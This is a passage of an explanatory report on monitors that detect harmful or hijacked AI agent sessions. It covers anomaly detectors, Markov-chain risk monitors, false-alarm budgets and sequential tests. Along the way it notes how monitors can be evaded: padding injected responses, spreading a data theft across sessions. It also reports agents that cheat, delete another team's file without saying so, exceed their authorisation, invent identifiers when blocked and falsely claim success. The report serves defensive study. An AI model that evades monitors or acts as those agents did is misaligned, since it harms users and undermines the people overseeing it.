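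The mistakes show how little the order of calls can reveal. One harmless agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified this as data theft. A real theft in the same test also began with a database query, after which the agents compressed and uploaded the data. Whether such a sequence is theft depends on who receives the data and whether they are entitled to it. Del Rosario told the model that most business workflows are harmless and gave it examples, but its scores did not change.

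### Moving to another benchmark

All of these detectors might do worse on a different company's agents. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by training five detectors on AgentDrift and applying them to AgentDojo, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. When they trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks instead, the AUROCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.996.

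The near-perfect score came from a detector that counts words and pairs of words. It was so high because five fixed phrases that the benchmark uses in its attacks occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only looked for these phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occurred in 94.7% of the sessions in which the agent resisted the attack, so the detector had largely learned to detect attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. AgentDrift has similar flaws. For example, the number 2026 appears in 74% of its harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones.

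Detectors that ignore content can also learn such shortcuts. On AgentDrift, attacked sessions tended to have shorter responses. Abbasi and colleagues tested a network that took tool names and response lengths as input, and its recall fell from 68.2% to zero when they added 1,200 characters to each planted response. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still succeed, but attackers write the planted text, so they can easily lengthen it.

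One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work across benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, based on the tools' names and arguments but not their responses. It was not trained on either benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with one language model and 0.934 with another. Meta had previously evaluated it on AgentDojo, which may have helped. Hiding the tools' names lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765, so it would presumably also do worse with tools whose names are uninformative.

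## Can a model of the agent's states predict harm before it happens?

The detectors described so far test whether a session is unusual or resembles a known attack. An operator wants to know whether the session will lead to harm, and its rarity doesn't determine that.

A monitor can instead estimate the risk directly. Engineers describe the agent's situation with a small number of states, mark some as unsafe, and fit a Markov chain to past runs. During a new run, the monitor calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state from the current one and intervenes if the chance is too high. Few researchers have tried this on language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found only one example among them, and one more outside its formal search.

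### A robot, a stove and a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei, Poskitt and Sun, 2025, revised 2026), the review's example, illustrates its approach with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel from the porch are each safe, but doing both becomes dangerous if the robot then stays away too long.

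An expert first chooses some predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. In this example, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for ten minutes.

ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases it turned the stove on next, which gives a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. To avoid probabilities of zero, ProbGuard adds a constant α, set to 1, to the count of every valid transition:

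P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can validly follow i. Impossible moves, such as a car reaching its destination after it has crashed, keep a probability of zero. If three states can follow the robot's current state, 31/184 becomes 32/187, or 17.1%, and a valid move that the robot has never made gets 1/187, or 0.5%.

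The chance of staying safe follows from these probabilities. Let p(s) be the probability that a run now in state s never becomes unsafe. It is 0 in the unsafe state and 1 in any state from which the unsafe state is unreachable. In every other state, it is the average over the possible next states:

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · p(s′)

A program called a model checker solves these equations for all states together. Solving them took 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Because the chain stays fixed during use, ProbGuard can store the answers and look them up in under 50 milliseconds.

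ProbGuard intervenes when p(s) falls below a threshold θ. In one illustration, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and p is 0.86, below the θ of 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt that names the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition. It can also halt the run.

### Warnings in a driving simulator

Wang and Wei tested the method on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code. Apollo is not a language model, so this test shows how well the chain predicts violations by a driving system, but not by an AI agent.

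Traffic laws often set a deadline, such as ten seconds to stop when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. A Markov chain does not track how long the light has been yellow, so the researchers added a countdown to the state. The run becomes unsafe if the countdown ends before the car stops.

One study fitted a chain to 30 runs of each of seven scenarios and measured how long before a violation the first warning came. It also checked for false alarms on safe runs.

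| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives warning times of up to 15.84 seconds without false alarms and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. The longer figure is of little use, because at that threshold the monitor flagged every safe run. At the threshold without false alarms, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, which is too late for most interventions. The safe runs came from only six scenarios. If each was run once, an actual false-positive rate of almost 40% could still have produced no false alarms.

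A difficult left turn helps explain why the threshold matters so much. For a slow car, the chain gave a 47.15% risk of collision with no priority traffic or pedestrians ahead and 56.78% with a priority vehicle ahead. The chance of staying safe is therefore about 53% or 43%, so both situations fall below a threshold of 0.7 and are flagged, but neither is flagged at 0.3.

Wang and Wei also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. ProbGuard usually warned earlier, but in three scenarios REDriver at its most cautious setting warned earlier than ProbGuard did at a threshold of 0.3. The paper reports no false-positive rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which monitor better balances early warnings against false alarms.

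### Halting a household agent

The other test did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which controlled a simulated household robot. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. The last two columns of the table compare each setting with these rates.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
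| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten under it. This reduction alone does not show that the monitor can predict harm, because halting every run immediately would reduce unsafe behaviour by 100%.

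A rough estimate from these figures, which is not in the paper, is that the chain separates dangerous runs from harmless ones only slightly better than chance. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so each run was apparently either unsafe or successful. The prevented share then approximates recall, and the lost share approximates the false-positive rate. Plotting these two rates for the four halting rules and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for halting runs at random.

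Warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Halting it at a threshold of 0.3 kept about as many tasks but left twice as many unsafe runs.

### Why might a warning help?

Wang and Wei did not test whether a general reminder to be careful would have helped as much, so the improvement does not show that the agent used the prediction.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for a different kind of monitor, in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so not all of the gains depended on correct predictions. On office-style tasks, agents that consulted a prediction changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved in at most 20% of cases.

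Blocking actions based on the prediction was more effective on those tasks. It raised safety scores for all four language models tested, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but used over six times as many tokens. On household tasks, however, blocking lowered the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for three of the four models. These monitors do not use Markov chains, but ProbGuard also relies on the agent responding sensibly to a warning.

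Blocking individual actions can also backfire. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the two agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents tried other unsafe actions, such as inventing customer identifiers. Both used small open models, so agents with stronger models might respond better. Halting the whole run prevents further unsafe attempts but leaves the task unfinished.

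Judging a session early is also difficult for monitors that read its text. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best language model had an average F1 of 80.34 on complete sessions but 64.43 on partial ones. The partial versions of unsafe sessions ended just after the first risky action, so their input included the action that a monitor would have to predict.

### How many runs does the chain need?

Wang and Wei adapt a mathematical guarantee for the chain's predictions. It says how many times past runs must have visited each state for the predicted probability to be within ε of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence:

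n ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (max |1/2 − pⱼ| − 2ε/3)²]

Here pⱼ is the estimated probability of moving to state j, and the maximum is over all possible next states. δ′ is the allowed chance of failure for each state. The amplification factor B measures how much a small error in one transition can grow over a whole run.

Suppose B is 1, the allowed error is 0.05, the chance of failure per state is 0.01, and the state has two equally likely successors. The formula then gives about 1,280 visits to that state (1.21 × 800 × 5.30 × 0.249).

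The number of visits required to each state grows with the square of the factor B. If B were 10, each state would need about 128,000 visits. In the driving tests, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so each state would need at least about 10¹⁷ visits.

The factor is so large because the car's state hardly ever changes. Suppose that in each control cycle a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving and the same chance of crashing. It will eventually do one or the other, so the probability of a crash is 1/2. If the model overestimates the chance of a crash in each cycle at 3 in 100,000, the predicted probability becomes 3/4. An error of 0.00002 in one transition probability causes an error of 0.25 in the prediction.

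The researchers therefore dropped the smoothing for driving and used raw frequencies, which come with a weaker guarantee. With an allowed error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires 185 to 1,016 runs. The underlying theorem concerns the chance of failure from the start of a run, but the monitor needs the chance from the car's current state. For the household agent, they kept the smoothing and calculated that they needed 530 to about 100,000 runs. The upper figure looks too low, because the largest factor they measured there was 481, for which the formula gives more than ten million visits per state.

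Both tests used 30 runs per scenario or task, far fewer than any of these requirements. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. If 12 of 30 runs end badly, the estimated risk is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%, so the true risk could be on either side of a threshold of 0.5. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as very low in certainty, their lowest grade, which means that further studies will probably find substantially different figures.

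### From safe steps to a leak

The household robot's predicates describe one particular hazard, whereas the states in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) apply to many kinds of office work. Each state records the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how easily someone could undo its actions. Twelve rules assign each state one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at the elevated level, and one that has also used the network in a way that cannot be undone is at the violated level.

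The violated state is absorbing, which means that a run that enters it never leaves. A simpler version for the support agent has three states. In the clear state, the agent has read nothing sensitive. In the exposed state, it has. In the leaked state, it has sent the data to the wrong person. Suppose the probabilities for each step are:

| From | To clear | To exposed | To leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
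| Clear | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leaked | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let Q be the part of this table that covers moves among the clear and exposed states. Its rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 0.9). The fundamental matrix is

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of steps that a run spends in a state before it is absorbed. Here the rows of N are (5, 10) and (0, 10). An agent that starts in the clear state spends five steps there and ten in the exposed state on average, so it leaks data after 15 steps.

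Multiplying N by the chances of leaking from each state, 0 and 0.1, gives a probability of 1 that the agent eventually leaks, whichever state it starts in. Dhodapkar and Pishori get the same result for their five levels and say it shows that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. But the result follows from the design of the chain, which has no state for finishing the task. If the support agent also had a 0.2 chance of finishing at each step, and its chance of staying in the same state fell by 0.2, the probability of a leak would be 1/3 from the exposed state and 1/6 from the clear one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes chains of this kind, in which success and failure are both absorbing states.

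SafetyDrift avoids the problem in practice by multiplying the transition matrix by itself to calculate the risk over a limited number of steps. In the three-state example, the chance of a leak within five steps is 41% from the exposed state and 15% from the clear one.

### A strong result with a simple explanation

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs in which Claude Sonnet attempted 40 simulated office tasks. They fitted a separate chain for each of four task categories, using 285 runs, and tested the monitor on the other 72. It detected 94.7% of the violations with a false-positive rate of 11.8%, and its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% with a false-positive rate of 38.2%.

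However, the categories differed enormously in how often runs ended in a violation.

| Category | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A much simpler rule would flag every run in the first two categories and none in the others. Across all 357 runs, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The researchers kept the proportions of categories and violations the same in the test set, so on the 72 test runs the rule should match SafetyDrift's results exactly, catching 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flagging 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%).

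This comparison, which the paper does not include, suggests that the monitor's accuracy may come entirely from knowing the category and not from the Markov chain. The simple rule would also warn earlier, because it raises the alarm before the first step. To show that the chain adds something, a test would have to check whether the monitor can separate safe from unsafe runs within one category. Only data handling has enough of both, with 20 safe runs and 80 violations, and the paper does not report the monitor's accuracy for that category.

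The violation labels are also crude because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent. So an agent that reads customers' emails, removes all the personal details and sends a summary can count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations in communication tasks, where every run counted as a violation. An operator who halted every flagged run would stop nearly all communication tasks, including harmless ones.

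### Defining harm in advance

Although these tests are weak, predicting harm has an advantage over measuring rarity. In SafetyDrift's communication tasks, agents normally sent data out after reading it, so a baseline fitted to those runs would have rated this behavior as normal. A chain with a violated state assigns such runs a high risk however common they are. It can also assign a low risk to a rare event that does not lead to harm, such as a customer exporting their own data.

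This advantage depends on having the right states. ProbGuard can only predict harms that an expert has described and that the predicates can detect. For the support agent, one predicate might check whether a reply contains another customer's records, which would require the reply's content and a list of who owns which data. Wang and Wei warn that a poor choice of predicates can bias the risk estimates and that their mathematical guarantee does not cover such errors. The states and rules took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for driving. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a way to learn a compact model of an agent's behaviour from runs labelled only as successes or failures. This could reduce the need for expert predicates, but it requires examples of failure.

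A Markov chain also needs past runs that ended in harm or came close to it. Suppose the support agent has been in the exposed state 184 times and has never leaked anything. If that state has three valid successors, add-one smoothing gives a leak a probability of 1/187 per step. Over 50 steps in that state, the predicted risk is about 24%, all of it from the constant the engineer added to the counts.

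The chain also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Wang and Wei list this among the main threats to their results, and fitting one chain to several kinds of task can easily violate the assumption, as it did with the support agent's complaints and data requests. SafetyDrift's states retain some history, because they record the highest levels of data access and tool use reached so far, but a statistical test still rejected the assumption. Adding one earlier state raised the accuracy of predicting the next state from 75.3% to 81.6%. It did not change the monitor's detection rate or false-positive rate, which is what one would expect if the category determined most of the alarms.

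*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends testing the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one before using a Markov chain. The test compares a model that uses only the current state with one that also uses the preceding state, and checks whether the second fits well enough to justify its extra parameters. A further check compares the predicted times to success with those in runs not used for fitting. If either check fails, the paper advises dividing the traces into more uniform groups. The predicted times passed on all seven sets of runs in the main validation, but those runs came from controlled simulations, and the paper leaves raw traces from standard agent benchmarks for future work.

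Finally, the predictions hold only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. A new model or prompt can change the transition probabilities, and ProbGuard does not update its chain during use. The chain also describes an agent that received no warnings, so once a ProbGuard warning changes the agent's plan, the predicted risk may no longer apply to the rest of the run.

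## How many alarms would be false, and what harm would raise none?

A monitor can catch most harmful sessions and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the software company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 10.7%, in the range of detectors that researchers have trained on tool-call records. It catches about 8 of the ten and raises about 10,700 false alarms among the other 99,990 sessions. At one minute per alarm, checking the false alarms would take 178 hours a day.

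### The base-rate argument

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, follows from three numbers:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. With the company's numbers, precision is 0.07%. For half the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to πR/(1 − π), or about 0.008%, which is 8 false alarms a day. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would still need a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

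The same monitor looks much better on a test set with many attacks:

| Share of sessions that are harmful | Precision | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 44% | 1.25 |
| 1% | 6.8% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 139 |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1,390 |

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in these evaluations, and none varied that share.

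The argument goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), in which Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson predicted that no one would care by then when an alarm went off.

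Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations, steel mills and ships suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A precision of 50% is therefore a lenient target. When Axelsson compared published results with the requirement, two anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, but the hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues had tested on system calls came close to meeting it.

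Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision for detectors of hijacked agents, assuming that 2% of sessions are attacked, which is 200 times the share in the company's example.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
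| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The logistic regression has a respectable AUROC but raises 12 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% of sessions were attacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

A word-counting detector in the same test raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but it had probably learned the benchmark's templates. That is also too few sessions to show that a monitor is good enough, since the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or 400 false alarms a day at the software company. An engineer would need about 39,000 harmless test sessions with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.008%.

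### Setting a threshold from an alarm budget

An operator can start from the number of false alarms that staff have time to investigate. If they can handle 20 a day out of 100,000 sessions, the budget is a false-positive rate of 0.02%, and the threshold is the score that 0.02% of harmless sessions exceed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) writes the general problem as

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

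where t is the threshold, R₁ the recall, R₀ the false-positive rate and α the budget. AUROC is a poor guide to this choice because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. An operator who can put a value on each catch and a cost on each false alarm can maximise the difference instead.

A single limit on false alarms can leave some agents with far more of them than others. Suppose 90,000 of the company's daily sessions are support enquiries and 10,000 are long reports. A limit of 1% allows 1,000 false alarms a day. If reports vary more than enquiries, all 1,000 could come from reports, and one report in ten would raise a false alarm even though the overall limit was met. The company could set a limit for each group, but it would need enough sessions from each to calibrate a separate threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does not claim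 to control false alarms by group, because several parts of its benchmark had too few examples.

Dividing one false-alarm budget among several detectors, as *agentnorm* does, is cautious. When two detectors tend to flag the same sessions, their combined false-alarm rate is lower than the sum of their separate rates. In the library's experiment on synthetic runs, five detectors with a total budget of 1% flagged 0.7% of harmless runs.

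Keeping the false-positive rate very low requires a lot of data. If a rate of 0.008% is divided equally among five detectors, each is allowed 0.0016%, and *agentnorm*'s calibration rule then requires at least 62,500 harmless sessions. A company with 100,000 sessions a day could collect these in less than a day, but one with 50 a day would need more than three years, and its agent would change many times in that period.

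The budget also determines what the monitor can catch. In *agentnorm*'s test with planted anomalies, a budget of 1% gave very different results for different anomalies:

| Planted anomaly | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| A tool never used before | 100% |
| Access to another customer's data | 100% |
| The same call ten times in a row | 100% |
| Three extra copies of normal calls | 98.7% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% |
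| One result 30 times its usual size | 26.1% |
| One result ten times its usual size | 4.8% |

Given the detection rates in the last three rows, a patient thief could lower the chance of an alarm by splitting a theft across sessions. Ten sessions that each return ten times the usual data yield as much as one that returns a hundred times the usual data. If detections are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten raises an alarm is about 39%, compared with 69% for the single large theft. Even with a false-alarm budget of 20%, which would allow 20,000 false alarms a day at the software company, the monitor would miss most of the tenfold results. The 1% budget is over a hundred times looser than the 0.008% that the base-rate calculation requires, and with a stricter budget the monitor would catch fewer large results.

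Some monitors stay within their false-alarm budget by never raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* trained 48 versions of a monitor that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail, and set their alarm thresholds for a false-alarm budget of 10%. Of these, 25 raised no alarm on any test run. The monitor sorts runs into a few risk levels, and in these 25 versions so many successful runs reached the highest level that raising alarms even at that level would have exceeded the budget. The method worked on one benchmark of customer-service tasks, where one version had a false-positive rate of 8.8% and a recall of 83.7%.

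### The error of testing again after every run

Operators also track the share of sessions that raise an alarm, because a rise can reveal a change that no single session would. If the share hasn't changed, an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, run once, will still report a rise 5% of the time. Running the test after every session makes a false alarm more likely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that such a test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even when nothing has changed.

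*agentnorm*'s developers measured the effect on 20,000 simulated streams of 10,000 runs each, with the share of flagged runs fixed at 1%.

| Test | Streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test, once, at the end | 4.3% |
| Ordinary test after every run | 34.9% |
| Common approximation, after every run from the 30th | 44.2% |
| Sequential test after every run | 3.1% |

A sequential test allows for repeated checking. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if its chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most α. A simple version keeps a running value E, which starts at 1. To test for a rise from 1% to 2%, it doubles E after each flagged run, since a flagged run is twice as likely at the higher rate. After each unflagged run, it multiplies E by 0.98/0.99. If the true rate is still 1%, the average factor is

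0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so E has no tendency to grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check E after every run and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. *agentnorm* uses a mixture of such values, so that it does not have to guess the new rate in advance.

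The drawback is delay. If the rate doubles to 2%, the simple version takes about 770 runs to rise from 1 to 20. *agentnorm*'s test took a median of 879 runs when the rate doubled after 100 runs, and 2,724 when it doubled after 5,000. The later change took longer to detect because a long normal period counts as evidence that nothing is wrong. A company with 100,000 sessions a day would barely notice the delay, but at 50 a day, even 879 runs take over two weeks.

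*Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem in a system that uses a language model to grade other models' answers. An ordinary test, run repeatedly, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams with one dataset and 67% with another, while a sequential test raised them on 3%. A classical change detector with a calibrated limit also controlled false alarms, but it missed a subtle change that the sequential test usually found.

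None of these tests would find the ten harmful sessions. Those sessions add about 8 alarms to a daily total of 10,700, which varies by about 100 from day to day by chance alone. A test on the alarm rate can only detect changes that affect many sessions.

### Harm that is part of the baseline

If harmful sessions were common, a much larger share of a good detector's alarms would be real. But a baseline fitted to past sessions would then have learned the harm as normal behaviour.

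Some models misbehave often. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent must free up space in a shared store of compiled software. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

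Suppose a baseline could recognise cheating perfectly and gave it exactly the probability with which it occurs in these tests. Its surprise scores would be:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Surprise of a cheating run | Surprise of an honest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.47 | 0.99 |

At the support agent's threshold of 5, cheating would not raise an alarm for any of the three models, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash an honest run would be more surprising than a cheating one. Cheating may be rarer, and therefore more surprising, in everyday work than in scenarios that test for it. But a real baseline is also much cruder than this one. For an agent whose job is to delete files, deleting another team's file looks routine unless the log records who owns the file.

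*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions without any attacker. Its benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent is not authorised to take. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has all the contact details it needs, but it can also look through private sales records and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took at least one unauthorised action in 57.1% of runs, and the most capable models ranged from 43% to 61%.

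The violations also recurred. For the three models with the highest violation rates, tasks that led to a violation at least once did so in 83% to 86% of repeated runs on average. If an agent keeps receiving such a task, the violation will be common in its own baseline. Partial pooling does not help, since copies of an agent that use the same model probably commit the same violation. The most common violation was reading more data than the task required, typically in the first half of a run, when the permitted work is also mostly reading.

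Cao and colleagues built every task to contain a temptation to overstep, so their rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The tasks did not force agents to overstep, however. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation.

Cao and colleagues detected violations by comparing each call with a list of unauthorised calls for that task. Such a rule catches the hundredth violation as easily as the first, whereas a baseline becomes less sensitive each time it is updated with one. But someone has to write the list, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would miss a violation nobody had anticipated.

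A baseline from a better-behaved agent might make common misconduct stand out. But agents that use different models also differ in many harmless ways, so the monitor would flag much of the monitored agent's ordinary work too. Human review before each refit would be more reliable, but slow.

### Harmless sessions that look strange

Novelty can also raise alarms when there is no harm. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. With 2% of sessions attacked, 11.7% of its alarms were correct when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A company whose customers often make unusual but legitimate requests should therefore expect a higher rate of false alarms than the one measured on a benchmark.

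Unfamiliar tools have an even larger effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, the false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the network that reads tool sequences. Training the network with some names hidden kept its rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. When they tested the logistic regression on an entirely new kind of work, resetting its threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions lowered the false-positive rate, but only to an average of 22% to 31%.

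Sometimes an operator can predict which legitimate users will look suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking system card* says that monitoring for misuse of the model's hacking abilities will probably flag some valuable work. OpenAI therefore runs a trusted-access programme for people who defend computer systems. The software company could do something similar for customers who regularly export their own records.

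### What operators use now

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection uses statistical detectors to pick out sessions, a language model to judge those sessions, and a third layer to examine individual tool calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that the service was in private preview. Each finding includes a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions, which addresses Sommer and Paxson's complaint that anomaly detectors report only that something is unusual.

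Pogorelec's example is an agent that lists a company's stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. These calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule. The first layer can flag the session as unusual, but deciding whether the user is checking stock or copying the catalogue requires knowledge of the business. Google is working on letting customers describe such anomalies in their own words and test the descriptions on past sessions.

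The service needs the text of prompts and responses, so it does not work with logs that contain only metadata. It also analyses sessions separately from the running agent, which avoids slowing the agent down but means a finding may come too late to stop the harm. Google Cloud's documentation does not give a false-positive rate or recall.

OpenAI monitors its models when its own staff use them. One lesson from "monitoring them in internal production", according to the GPT-5.4 system card, was that coding models such as GPT-5.3-Codex had limited ability to pursue a goal over a long period. The card doesn't describe the monitoring's design or give its error rates, so the monitoring can't be compared closely with Google's service.

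AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains in more detail how a language-model monitor works, although the institute uses it in evaluations and not to protect a running service. The monitor reads the agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions and labels both the whole run and individual actions as cheating or not. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much cheating it misses using examples that people had found. The institute treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Unlike a baseline, such a monitor can flag behaviour that occurs in most runs, because it checks each run against the rules of the task.

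### A statistical score as a first filter

The main advantage of a first layer that uses little compute is that a language model then reads far fewer sessions. With a false-positive rate of 10.7%, it would read about 10,700 a day instead of 100,000. If it performed on these as AlignmentCheck did in Abbasi and colleagues' test, with a recall of 84.7% and a false-positive rate of 22.1%, and the two layers made independent errors, together they would catch 6.5 of the ten harmful sessions and raise about 2,400 false alarms. For at least half the alarms to be real, the language model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.06% of the harmless sessions it reads, which are the most unusual of the harmless sessions.

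*StepShield* (2026) measured the savings from a similar arrangement. Its first stage settled 74.2% of an agent's steps without a language model, which reduced the cost by the same proportion. But this stage uses text patterns written in advance, not a baseline fitted to past behaviour. The savings may also be small in dollars. At *StepShield*'s figure of $0.0003 per step for a language-model check, checking all the company's sessions, at five calls each, would cost about $150 a day, and the filter would reduce this to about $39. A filter would save more if sessions were longer or each check were more expensive.

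A detector that needs little compute can also find failures that a language model misses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors on runs in which an agent reports success although it has failed. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a small classifier that uses the structure of the run found 72% of these cases, and the best language-model judge found 13%. The classifier took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. Half the classifier's alarms were false. Each method caught some cases that the other missed, which is a reason to let the classifier raise its own alarms instead of only choosing what the judge reads. However, these results are for a trained classifier and for failures that were not attacks.

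The most important arrangement here uses a baseline fitted to normal behaviour to select agent sessions for a language model to judge, but no one seems to have published a test of it. Google runs a similar system but has not published error rates. A useful test would report how many harmful sessions the baseline fails to select, because the language model never judges those.

The sessions removed would include common misconduct, because the baseline rates it as normal. A simple remedy is to also send the language model a random sample of unflagged sessions. If the support agent falsely promises refunds in 1% of its sessions, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those sessions. The same sample would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of the day's ten rare harmful sessions, so the company would still need a detector for those.
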